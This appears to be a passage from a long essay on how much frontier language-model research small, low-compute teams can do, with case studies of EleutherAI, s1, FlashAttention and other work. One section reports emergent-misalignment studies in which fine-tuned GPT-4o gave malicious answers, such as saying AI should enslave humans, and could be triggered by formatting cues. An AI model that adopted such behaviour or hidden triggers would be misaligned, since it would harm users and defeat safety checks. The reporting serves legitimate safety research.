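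A small team can see something important without being able to establish it. EleutherAI's volunteers had planned to stop training their model at the end of its dataset, but the loss was still falling, so they started going through the data again, and the model kept improving. A few months later, DeepMind published what became known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. EleutherAI later described its run as a first hint of that result. The team couldn't have fitted a scaling law itself, because that takes many runs at different sizes and it had the hardware for only one.

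Its less compute-intensive findings hold up better. While evaluating the model, the volunteers noticed that scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, depended heavily on how they asked for the answer. Using the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer, instead of to the letter beside it, raised scores by about as much as going from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion. Anyone comparing models needed to know this, and the volunteers discovered it without a new training run.

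Other developers heavily used what EleutherAI published. The developers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model larger than Black and colleagues' own, told them that it was trained on the Pile. Many research groups also adopted EleutherAI's software for testing language models. Datasets and testing tools influence research on models of every size, though producing them is not quite the same as inventing a method that the best models use.

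EleutherAI found it harder to keep people than computers. After February 2022 the group went quiet. Some leaders founded a company, Conjecture, and others joined OpenAI or Stability AI. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, the project taught volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asked them to work for free. Stella Biderman, who stayed, spent that summer planning to reorganise the group as a non-profit research institute.

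The group's purpose also shifted to studying how language models work. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only tied for sixth among public models, and EleutherAI no longer needed to train large models for outsiders to study. In December it released Pythia, a set of models with up to 13 billion parameters, designed for studying how a model changes during training. Two papers cited Pythia within a week. EleutherAI had earlier offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests.

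### Dividing the work

Ruder's essay makes a more modest claim than the strong view. He expects academics to develop methods, check them on small models, and share them for others to scale up. His example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, without the usual step of first training another model to predict those preferences. Its inventors tested it on models including GPT-2-large, by then small and old, which they fine-tuned on film reviews. They published code that worked with common tools, and others quickly applied DPO to newer models such as Llama 2.

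A researcher answering a question under *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* calls access to compute a "medium-sized deal". The researcher says academics can often show that an idea works on a model with around 7 billion parameters, but somebody with a larger budget then has to like the result enough to try it at scale. The researcher also regularly dropped ideas for lack of compute and knows others who did the same, and a list of successes like DPO leaves those ideas out.

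The division of labour leaves small groups dependent on someone else's choice. The essayist thinks very few academic papers have any real impact, partly because academics don't know which problems matter most inside the leading companies. This is one person's impression, and many of those papers may have had little impact because their ideas weren't good, but it is still a reason not to count every promising small result as a contribution to the frontier.

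Even a well-funded lab has to choose what to test. Patel asked Sutskever how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer without as much compute as its rivals. Sutskever replied that those rivals spend so much of their compute on serving customers that SSI had enough to convince itself and others, which a small team can't claim.

A small team's idea may also reach large labs through an intermediary. People working on open models spread DPO, and EleutherAI helped spread rotary embeddings, a way of representing how far apart two tokens are in a transformer. Another group had invented the technique in 2021. EleutherAI promoted it, used it in GPT-J, and then showed that it worked in a model with 20 billion parameters. Meta's Llama models later used it as well. Intermediaries like this make an idea less risky for a large lab to try, because they have already shown that it works at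 medium scale.

Researchers also need their peers to take small experiments seriously. *The Quiet Crisis in Computer Science Academia* (2026), a blog post, argues that reviewers increasingly see a new mechanism as incomplete if its inventors have tried it only on modest tests. Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs, which suggests that reviewers didn't generally require large experiments between 2022 and 2024. They may still have been stricter about pretraining methods, since accepted papers on those used more GPUs.

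### Fields open to a small budget

Ruder and the forum researcher both list areas where a lack of compute matters less. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, a guide for prospective students, gives a similar list. It advises against a PhD for people who want to work on video generation or large models that combine text with images, where scale mostly decides who is ahead.

| Field | Example of the work | Who suggests it |
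|---|---|---|
| Efficient methods | Cheaper fine-tuning, better filtering of training data | Ruder |
| Controlled small-scale studies | Training tiny models on artificial languages to see when an ability appears | Ruder |
| Subjects with little data | Languages that people speak more than they write | Ruder |
| Reasoning | Combining a model with tools that check its answers | Ruder |
| Evaluation | Building better tests of what models can do | All three |
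| Interpretability | Working out how a model produces its answers internally | Forum researcher, PhD guide |
| Red-teaming | Looking for ways to make a model misbehave | Forum researcher |
| Theory | Explaining why a training method works | Forum researcher, PhD guide |

Developing efficient methods is the clearest way for a small team to produce something that might be used in the best models. Evaluation, interpretability and red-teaming mostly lead to discoveries about how models behave, and the forum researcher notes that an academic lab can afford to run a frontier model or fine-tune one briefly.

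Reasoning is the entry on Ruder's list that has held up worst. When he wrote it, no lab had released a model like o1. Large labs have since put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, and Sutskever repeated rumours in 2025 that some use more for it than for pretraining. A small team can still study the methods on one machine, as the follow-up work on GRPO shows, but it has little chance of training the best reasoning model.

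Access is a harder limit for research on model behaviour, even when a lab lets outsiders use its best model. Outsiders usually can't inspect the model's parameters, so an interpretability researcher can study an open-weight model in detail on a few GPUs and still not know whether a closed model has the same mechanism.

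## Where research ends and application development begins

People disagree about small teams partly because they disagree about what counts as research. Goedecke's examples include Anthropic's "skills", while Altman was talking about training foundation models. Someone who counts only pretraining as language-model research would call skills application development (building useful things with existing models) and conclude that small teams do almost no research. They would seem to do most of it if every clever use of a model counted.

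### Three tests

Three tests give a better dividing line: whether the work makes a claim about models or training in general (generality), whether that claim could have turned out false (falsifiability), and whether other people can build on the result (reuse).

Generality helps distinguish research from application development, because nearly all engineering teaches somebody something. A company that gets a model to sort its invoices learns mostly about its invoices. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), which studies which models suit which kinds of research, considers only work whose conclusions should hold, to some degree, for a model's future behavior. No experiment covers every model, though, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats generalizing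 from one model to others as a major problem for the field. The test therefore can't require a universal claim, only one that extends to models or data the researchers didn't try, so that someone else can check it there.

The requirement of falsifiability excludes work that would have counted as a success whatever happened. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) examined falsifiability in position papers, which argue for a view, at two large machine-learning conferences. Only 0.5% of submissions stated outright what would prove them wrong, although an automated classifier judged that readers could infer it from every one. The study proposes that each paper include one sentence naming the observation or experiment that would undermine its central claim. Experimental papers may well be clearer about this, but a small team would still benefit from writing that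 sentence before paying for GPUs.

Reuse is the easiest of the three criteria to dispute, because large labs keep many of their results secret, and an unpublished scaling law at OpenAI is surely research. The sensible reading is that someone other than the people who did the work must be able to use it, and that person can be a colleague. Secret work can then meet this criterion, though it doesn't help outsiders.

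These three tests don't measure importance. A student who repeats a well-known experiment can pass all of them, but frontier research also has to produce a top model, a method that others adopt or an important discovery.

### Seven cases

| Work | Generality | Falsifiability | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product that calls a model through an interface | No | Makes no claim about models | Rarely |
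| A prompt tuned for one customer | No | Yes, for that customer | Rarely |
| A fine-tune for one company | No | Yes, for that company | Only if the company releases it |
| A fine-tune that tests a claim about training | Yes | Yes | Yes, with published data and code |
| An agent framework compared under controlled conditions | Yes, if the result holds across models | Yes | Yes |
| A new benchmark | Only by implication | Partly | Yes |
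| A new optimizer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fine-tune done for research can be technically identical to one done for an application. Betley and Evans's group trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code through a paid service, and a law firm might use the same kind of service to train it on 6,000 of its contracts. The group's work was research because it ran control experiments to answer a question about training, while the firm would be trying to get better contracts.

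An agent framework is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Comparing two frameworks is research if the team holds the model, the tasks and the token budget fixed. If the team also changes the model, nobody can tell which change helped. Even a clean comparison can support less than the frameworks' developers say. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined the top models on ten public benchmarks and found that more than half of the comparisons lacked at least one property people assume when they hear that a model is the best. For example, the lead might be tiny or vanish if one dataset were removed from the average.

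The three tests conflict most over benchmarks. A set of questions is very easy to reuse but states no claim, though it implies that a higher score means more of some ability, which can be false. Ruder warns in NLP News that models have probably been trained on any benchmark whose questions and answers are online, in which case the score partly measures memory. A team that checks what its scores measure is doing research by all three tests, while one that only publishes the questions has made a useful tool, much as a developer does when releasing an open-weight model without investigating anything.

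An optimizer that passes every test still has to be adopted, but a well-designed fine-tune can reveal something important about existing models by itself. Some of the best recent work by small groups used this kind of fine-tuning and involved no pretraining.

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest example is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in general. The nine authors came from universities, the UK's AI Security Institute and small organizations such as Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and one had no affiliation. OpenAI gave them compute credits, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported two of them.

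The paper gives no cost. OpenAI's list price for fine-tuning GPT-4o was $25 per million training tokens, so if the examples averaged 500 tokens, one run on all 6,000 would have cost about $75. The project needed many runs, and salaries must have cost far more, but almost anyone could have afforded the central experiment.

To measure the effect, the group asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

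In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The group therefore suggested that the intent implied by the training examples matters, not just the code in them. It also found the same effect after fine-tuning a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which ruled out the popular explanation that something in post-training was responsible.

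At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it through reinforcement learning. Inside GPT-4o, they found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the behavior in misaligned models. Further training on just 200 harmless examples seemed to undo the misalignment.

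That repair was less complete than it looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions. When the group told it to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, the rate was 25%. The same instruction still produced misaligned answers from models trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code. The group, which included four of the *Nature* paper's authors, also found a flaw in its earlier work. Training on insecure code for educational purposes, which had looked safe, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test questions contained similar educational language.

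The discovery also contributed to a training method called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behavior acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general trait. This resembles the educational control. Researchers including Daniel Tan, one of Betley's co-authors, proposed the method in 2025, and Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in training its production models. Anthropic's own researchers also worked on the technique, so the small groups share the credit. Still, outsiders contributed to a method that a large lab uses, and people outside the lab can confirm this.

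### Reasoning from 1,000 examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how little it would take to train a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. The ten researchers, mainly at Stanford and the University of Washington, collected about 59,000 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini write its reasoning and an answer for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two smaller models could already solve, and picked 1,000 examples across 50 subjects, favoring those with longer reasoning.

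Fine-tuning Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about $21 of compute at $3 per GPU-hour. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,200. Neither figure includes the Gemini calls, the failed experiments or the pretraining that Alibaba had already paid for.

| Model | AIME 2024, 30 competition problems | MATH500, 500 competition problems | GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions |
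|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, after fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, with control over reasoning length | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

s1 did not match the best models, but it beat o1-preview at competition mathematics. The paper claims that the base model already had much of the ability to reason and needed only a little fine-tuning to bring it out. In support of this, an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions correct, so the model can't have improved mainly by learning right answers. The choice of examples seemed to matter, since training on 1,000 random ones gave only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, but the test had only 30 problems, so the uncertainty is large. The team's interval for the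 full set ran from 13 points worse than its own selection to 20 points better.

The last improvement in s1's scores came from "budget forcing". When the model outputs the signal to stop thinking, the software deletes it and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. The software can also cut the thinking short. The team plotted accuracy against the amount of thinking, got a rising curve, and presented it as the first reproduction of the curves OpenAI had published for o1.

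That claim has not held up well. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025), an independent researcher in Ningbo, China, tested s1 and four other models on the same 30 AIME problems, using the s1 team's published outputs and paid access to the other models. Most of the curve came from cutting answers short, which makes any model do worse, including models with no special training in reasoning. Adding "Wait" had erratic effects. In s1 it helped the fourth time and hurt the fifth, as the model switched back and forth between answers to the same problem. By contrast, reinforcement learning taught DeepSeek's R1-Zero to think for longer and reach scores it couldn't reach before.

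Wu's criticism does not affect the result about 1,000 examples. It does show why the reuse test matters. One person without a cluster could check a prominent paper only because the s1 team had released its model, data and outputs.

The project still depended on two large companies, Alibaba for the model and Google for the reasoning examples, which came from Gemini. *Breaking the Resource Monopoly* (Huang, 2026) outlines post-training methods in which a model produces its own reasoning examples without human labels. These methods would remove the need for a stronger teacher like Gemini, but they would still require a pretrained model.

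### Reading individual neurons

Most interpretability researchers believed that a model spreads its concepts across many neurons, so instead of studying individual neurons, the obvious units, they turned to sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers have to train an autoencoder for each part of each model, and the result only approximates the original activity.

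Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, checked whether the extra networks were necessary. The four authors work at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Stanford, and ran their main tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. One task was verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the most important ones, and fixed all the others at their average activity. It then calculated

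faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the strength of the model's preference for the correct verb. M is the intact model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons working normally, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If the intact model prefers the correct verb by 5 points, the fully fixed one by 0, and the chosen neurons alone produce a preference of 4.5, they have a faithfulness of 0.9.

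About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, making the explanation as compact as one built from autoencoder features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those measured each layer's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the explanations about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features, and it needed one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for the team's version of the usual method.

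The paper gives no cost, but a model of this size fits on one GPU. Each verb task used only 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons and 40 to test them. Verb agreement is a simple behavior, but the team also tried slightly harder questions, which required the model to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. The team found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step and could change the answer by altering them. Anthropic had reported similar results on this task using more elaborate learned components.

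Others have since worked directly with neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) separates the concepts in a neuron by analyzing its weights, without running the model on any text. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a LessWrong post, describes about 20 hours of exploratory work on Google's open-weight Gemma-2-2B. It tentatively concludes that autoencoders help but aren't strictly necessary for some limited kinds of explanation.

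### What closed models put out of reach

Arora's team could not have done this work on GPT-4o, a closed model, because OpenAI keeps the model's weights, internal activity, training data and intermediate training checkpoints private.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed access also weakens research that uses only a model's answers. Companies change their models, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old ones. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the tests on those versions of GPT-3.5. A product like ChatGPT also adds hidden instructions, filters and search tools to its model, so a researcher can't tell which part produced a given answer.

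Closed products usually hide the probabilities behind an answer too. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands that a camper could make a pillow by stuffing a sweater with leaves, but not with water. The useful measurement is the probability the model assigns to "leaves" and to "water", since its top choice may be neither word. The table summarizes Michaelov and colleagues' conclusions.

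| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a behavior can happen | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how well a model performs | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explaining behavior from a model's outputs | Only if the company also supplies missing information, such as probabilities | Yes |
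| Explaining behavior from a model's internal activity | No | Sometimes |

Researchers who followed this standard fully would make few claims about the most capable models, because the leading companies keep those closed. But the standard fits the history of emergent misalignment well. A closed model, GPT-4o, was enough to show that the behavior can happen. To see how it developed, Betley's group needed an open-weight Qwen model, which it tested after every ten steps of fine-tuning. The group found no obvious point at which a developer could stop training early and keep the coding skill without the misalignment.

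Relying only on open models can also lead a team to miss an effect. With the insecure-code data, Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker recent models, so a team without access to GPT-4o might not have noticed it. Later groups used other data to produce it in models with as few as 500 million parameters, but they already knew what to look for.

Open weights have since let outsiders repeat much of OpenAI's internal analysis. At the University of Bonn, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did this for *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), using four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and autoencoders that other researchers had published. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62% without any harmful fine-tuning,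 and adjusting features in misaligned models could lower the rate to about 1%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. Researchers can't study this link from text alone either.

The Bonn group then wanted to know which pretraining documents had given the models their malicious characters, but the companies that released the weights hadn't disclosed the training data. The group instead searched a million documents from a public collection and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from them did. The group therefore learned something about which kinds of text cause misalignment,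 but it couldn't trace the features to the documents that produced them. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had trained their autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data.

A few developers release the data, training code and checkpoints along with the weights. EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM are the main examples. Researchers who lack the hardware to run a large open model can use services such as the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives them free access to the model's internal activity.

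### The case for building applications

Many sensible people would tell a small team to build something useful instead of doing research. Hugging Face, which trains models itself, opens its guide to training them with the warning "Maybe you don't need to train your own model." It says many projects failed because someone trained a model they didn't need. A company should first spend a few days seeing how far prompts, tools and post-training can take a good open model. It should consider pretraining only if those fall short, perhaps because the work involves a very specialized vocabulary or unusual hardware, or because a regulator needs to know exactly what went into the model.

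In 2024 Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian technology company Infosys, gave India similar advice, saying it should leave large language models to the companies spending billions on them and concentrate on applications and small models. That is probably right for most companies and many governments. But the advice is about where money does the most good, and is little evidence of what small teams can do. Hugging Face itself counts research as a good reason to pretrain a model, as long as the team begins with a clear question.

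Application work can also produce discoveries. In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure built on GPT-3, noticed that the model was better at arithmetic when a character explained each step. Google researchers, who may not have known about the players' finding, published a systematic study of the same technique, chain-of-thought prompting, in 2022. Large labs have since trained models to reason this way without a prompt.

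The players made an observation, and the researchers added comparisons across several models and many tasks. Someone who has tuned a prompt for one customer can often do a modest version of this with just some extra model calls. They can run the old and new prompts on other models and unfamiliar tasks, then publish the results even if the improvement disappears.

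## How much compute past innovations needed

A new optimizer or attention method becomes frontier research in the second sense when the best models adopt it. One way to judge whether small teams can do such work is to estimate how much compute researchers used to develop methods that leading models adopted. Barnett (2025) did this for 36 pretraining innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know how many of these methods researchers could still have developed if governments had capped their compute. His estimates also suggest what a team with little compute could have developed.

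### Barnett's 36 innovations

Barnett started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the most capable open-weight models when they came out in 2024 and had detailed training reports. He read the reports on these models and on three earlier models they built on, and listed the pretraining methods that the developers had used or named as an inspiration. The list includes the transformer, ways of splitting text into tokens, and ways of spreading a training run over many GPUs.

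For each method, he went back to the paper that introduced it and made two estimates where he could. The first is the total compute for every model the inventors trained for the paper, including those trained only for comparison. The second is the combined peak speed of their hardware, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100 counts for about 1,000 TFLOP/s. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

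The table gives seven of his estimates. The dollar figures are based on the price per operation in Hugo Vergnes's $998 run, so they show what the same computation might cost in 2026, not what the inventors paid.

| Innovation | What it does | Year | Compute, FLOP | Cost at Vergnes's price | Hardware, in H100s | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The basic design of the network | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $26 | 0.08 | Industry |
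| AdamW | Improves the Adam optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $12 | 0.3 | Academic |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals between layers at a steady size | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $91 | 0.15 | Academic |
| Rotary position embedding | Represents how far apart tokens are | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $64 | 1 | Industry |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention faster | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $410 | 2.5 | Academic |
| Multi-head latent attention | Saves memory while generating text | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $103,000 | Unknown | Industry |
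| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $255,000 | Unknown | Industry |

Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. By the figures in his appendix, 19 took less compute than Vergnes's run, and nine of those took a negligible amount. The median was about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost $780 at Vergnes's price. Multi-token prediction was the most expensive, and even that would cost only $460,000 to $2.2 million at the higher prices Denain and Wu assume.

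The hardware result is less certain, because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure. Of the 23 that do, 13 or 14 fit within eight H100s, depending on whether one right at the limit counts. If all 13 without a figure needed more than that, the share would be under 40%. Barnett points out that a team with little hardware can run it for longer, but eight H100s at 35% utilization would need more than four years to repeat the experiments on multi-token prediction.

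These figures strongly support Epoch AI's concession that inventing the transformer may not have taken much compute. The case that scaling-law research needed little compute is weaker, since DeepMind's Chinchilla study used about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $69,000 at Vergnes's price.

### Why FlashAttention needed no large run

FlashAttention shows how a small group can develop a method for very large models without training one. It speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others to decide which ones matter. For N tokens, the usual program calculates an N × N table of scores. It then turns each row into weights that add up to 1, using

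weight of score x_i = e^(x_i) / (sum of e^(x_j) over the whole row)

and uses those weights to average information from the tokens.

Moving numbers in and out of memory takes much of the time. Nvidia's A100 chip has 40 to 80 GB of main memory and only about 20 MB of on-chip memory, which is roughly ten times as fast. The usual program writes the full table to main memory and then reads it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into blocks small enough for the on-chip memory, so it never writes out the full table.

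The difficulty is that the sum in the formula covers a whole row, while the program sees one block at a time. It therefore keeps two numbers for each row: m, the largest score so far, and ℓ, the sum of e^(x − m) so far. It can combine two blocks exactly:

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂, where m is the larger of m₁ and m₂

Suppose the first block contains the scores 1 and 2, and the second contains 3 and 0. The first gives m₁ = 2 and ℓ₁ = 1.368, and the second gives m₂ = 3 and ℓ₂ = 1.050. The formula combines them into 1.553, the same sum we would get by processing all four scores at once. The program rescales its partial averages in the same way.

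FlashAttention recalculates the table when training works backwards through the network, instead of storing it. In a test on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, this increased the arithmetic by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Apart from rounding, FlashAttention gives the same output as standard attention, so the trained model should be just as good. Dao and colleagues proved mathematically that the outputs match, and anyone with one GPU can compare them. They also trained GPT-2 models on eight A100s, which confirmed that quality was unchanged and showed how much time the method saved. The medium-sized model took 6.9 days, compared with 21 days using Hugging Face's code and 11.5 using Nvidia's. A lab with a model a thousand times larger still has to check that FlashAttention is fast on its own machines, but has little reason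 to worry that it will make the model worse. Rotary embedding, by contrast, changes what the model calculates, so researchers have to train models to find out whether it helps.

Thirteen of Barnett's 36 innovations leave the mathematics unchanged in this way. But most of them divide a training run among many GPUs, so testing them takes many GPUs, if only briefly. One such scheme, PTD-P, used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is around $1,400 an hour. A small team could afford that for an afternoon if a cloud company would rent out such a large cluster for a few hours.

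FlashAttention suited a small team better because its benefit was visible on one GPU. The main constraint was skill, because Dao and colleagues had to write low-level GPU code. They warn that such code takes significant engineering effort and may not carry over to other kinds of chip.

### What "industry" means in the list

Barnett marks only seven of the 36 innovations as academic: AdamW, RMSNorm, FlashAttention, a way of splitting text into tokens, a GPU programming technique, a method for dividing long texts among GPUs, and the practice of finishing pretraining on high-quality data. He marks the other 29 as industry, and most come from companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepSeek, but the label covers companies of any size.

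Rotary embedding came from Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Shenzhen company that sells AI services to businesses. EqualOcean reports that Zhuiyi raised $41 million in its Series C round. A large lab spends several times that amount on compute every year.

Su described rotary embedding on his blog before he and his colleagues wrote it up as a paper. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Rotary embedding groups these numbers into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the angle between their arrows, so their positions affect the result only through the distance between them.

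The first evidence for the method was modest. *Rotary Position Embedding with Diverse Strengths* (Su, 2021) added it to an existing Chinese model and tested it on matching similar legal cases. With texts cut off at 512 tokens, accuracy rose from 68.10% to 68.29%. It reached 69.79% when the new model read up to 1,024 tokens. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then reported consistent gains over other methods on several sets of long texts.

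*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) is also marked as industry, but its origin is more mixed. It came from researchers at the University of Washington, Facebook AI Research, Hugging Face and a French university. Tim Dettmers, the first author, did most of the work as a visiting researcher at Facebook, so a large lab did play a part.

Dettmers and colleagues' method stores most of a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which roughly halves the memory it needs. But 8 bits allow only 255 evenly spaced levels, which must extend to the largest value. If that value is 60, the levels are 0.47 apart and anything smaller than about 0.24 is rounded to zero. They found that the extreme values were confined to a few positions in the model's internal lists of numbers, at most seven in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they kept those positions in 16 bits and converted the rest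 to 8.

The experiments took slightly less compute than Vergnes's run, because the team tested existing models instead of training new ones. The team still needed access to large models, because the extreme values spread to every layer only once a model reaches around 6.7 billion parameters.

The label "academic" can be misleading too. The work on finishing training with high-quality data took 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, about $83,000 at Vergnes's price, and the inventors of the method for dividing long texts had hardware equivalent to 400 H100s. But Noam Shazeer, working alone at Google, developed SwiGLU, a change to the transformer's layers that Llama 3 uses, with experiments that would cost about $370. For much of the list, then, the cost of the experiments doesn't explain why the inventors worked at large companies. Those companies had hired many of the best researchers, and employees may find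 it easier than outsiders to get a new method into a company's next model.

### A rising trend, and what is behind it

Later innovations took much more compute. Excluding those that used a negligible amount, Barnett found that compute use grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. The speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Performance per dollar improves by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of a typical set of experiments has nearly doubled each year.

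If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and, again excluding the negligible cases, 10²⁴ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $660,000 at Vergnes's price. At 35% utilization and $3 per GPU-hour, it would take 1,000 H100s about a month and cost $2.4 million. A well-funded small team could still pay for that, but an academic with four GPUs could not.

However, the trend probably overstates how fast the necessary compute is growing. Researchers with more hardware tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to. The trend line also partly compares older work from many places with recent work inside two well-equipped companies. Of the eight innovations on the list from 2024, the year both models came out, seven came from the companies that built the models (five from DeepSeek and two from Meta). An outsider's idea from that year had little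 time to reach either model.

### Costs outside the published experiments

Barnett's totals cover only the experiments that the inventors published. Some authors told Hao and colleagues that they had used extra GPUs for unpublished experiments. As a rough estimate, if published experiments are 10% to 23% of the total, the share that Denain and Wu found for final training runs, the median innovation would cost up to about $8,000 instead of $780, and multi-token prediction up to $2.5 million. Most of the listed innovations would still be within a small team's budget.

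A more serious limit is that the list includes only innovations that succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar ideas failed. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 blog post, says that people had published many supposed improvements to the transformer, but very few worked well across different code and tasks. If one idea in fifty works, a team needs either the budget to test fifty or unusually good judgment about which to try.

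Barnett also counts only the original research, although others often have to test a method further before anyone uses it in a large model. For example, EleutherAI's volunteers compared rotary embedding with two older methods in models of 125 million parameters, and again in models of about 1.4 billion. Rotary embedding had the lowest loss both times, at 2.173 in the larger models compared with 2.223 for the next best method. These six runs took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly three times as much as Barnett counts for the original paper. The later test in GPT-NeoX-20B took about 500 times as much as the original paper, though EleutherAI trained that model for other reasons.

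Other omissions make it harder to apply the results to the frontier. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were leading open models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may depend on unpublished methods that took far more compute to find. Barnett also left out post-training. He suggests post-training methods may have taken less compute to develop, because post-training itself used less at the time. GRPO is consistent with this, but large labs have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

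He also weights every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the progress, particularly if the gains from some of them grow with scale.

### Compute and citations

Barnett studied a few dozen successes. Other researchers have looked at thousands of ordinary papers to see whether those that used more compute had more influence, measured mainly by citations.

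Hao and colleagues compared institutions' computing resources with the average citations their foundation-model papers received. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while total computing speed correlated more strongly. At ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences they studied that publishes its rejected papers, accepted papers had used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the two groups looked very similar overall.

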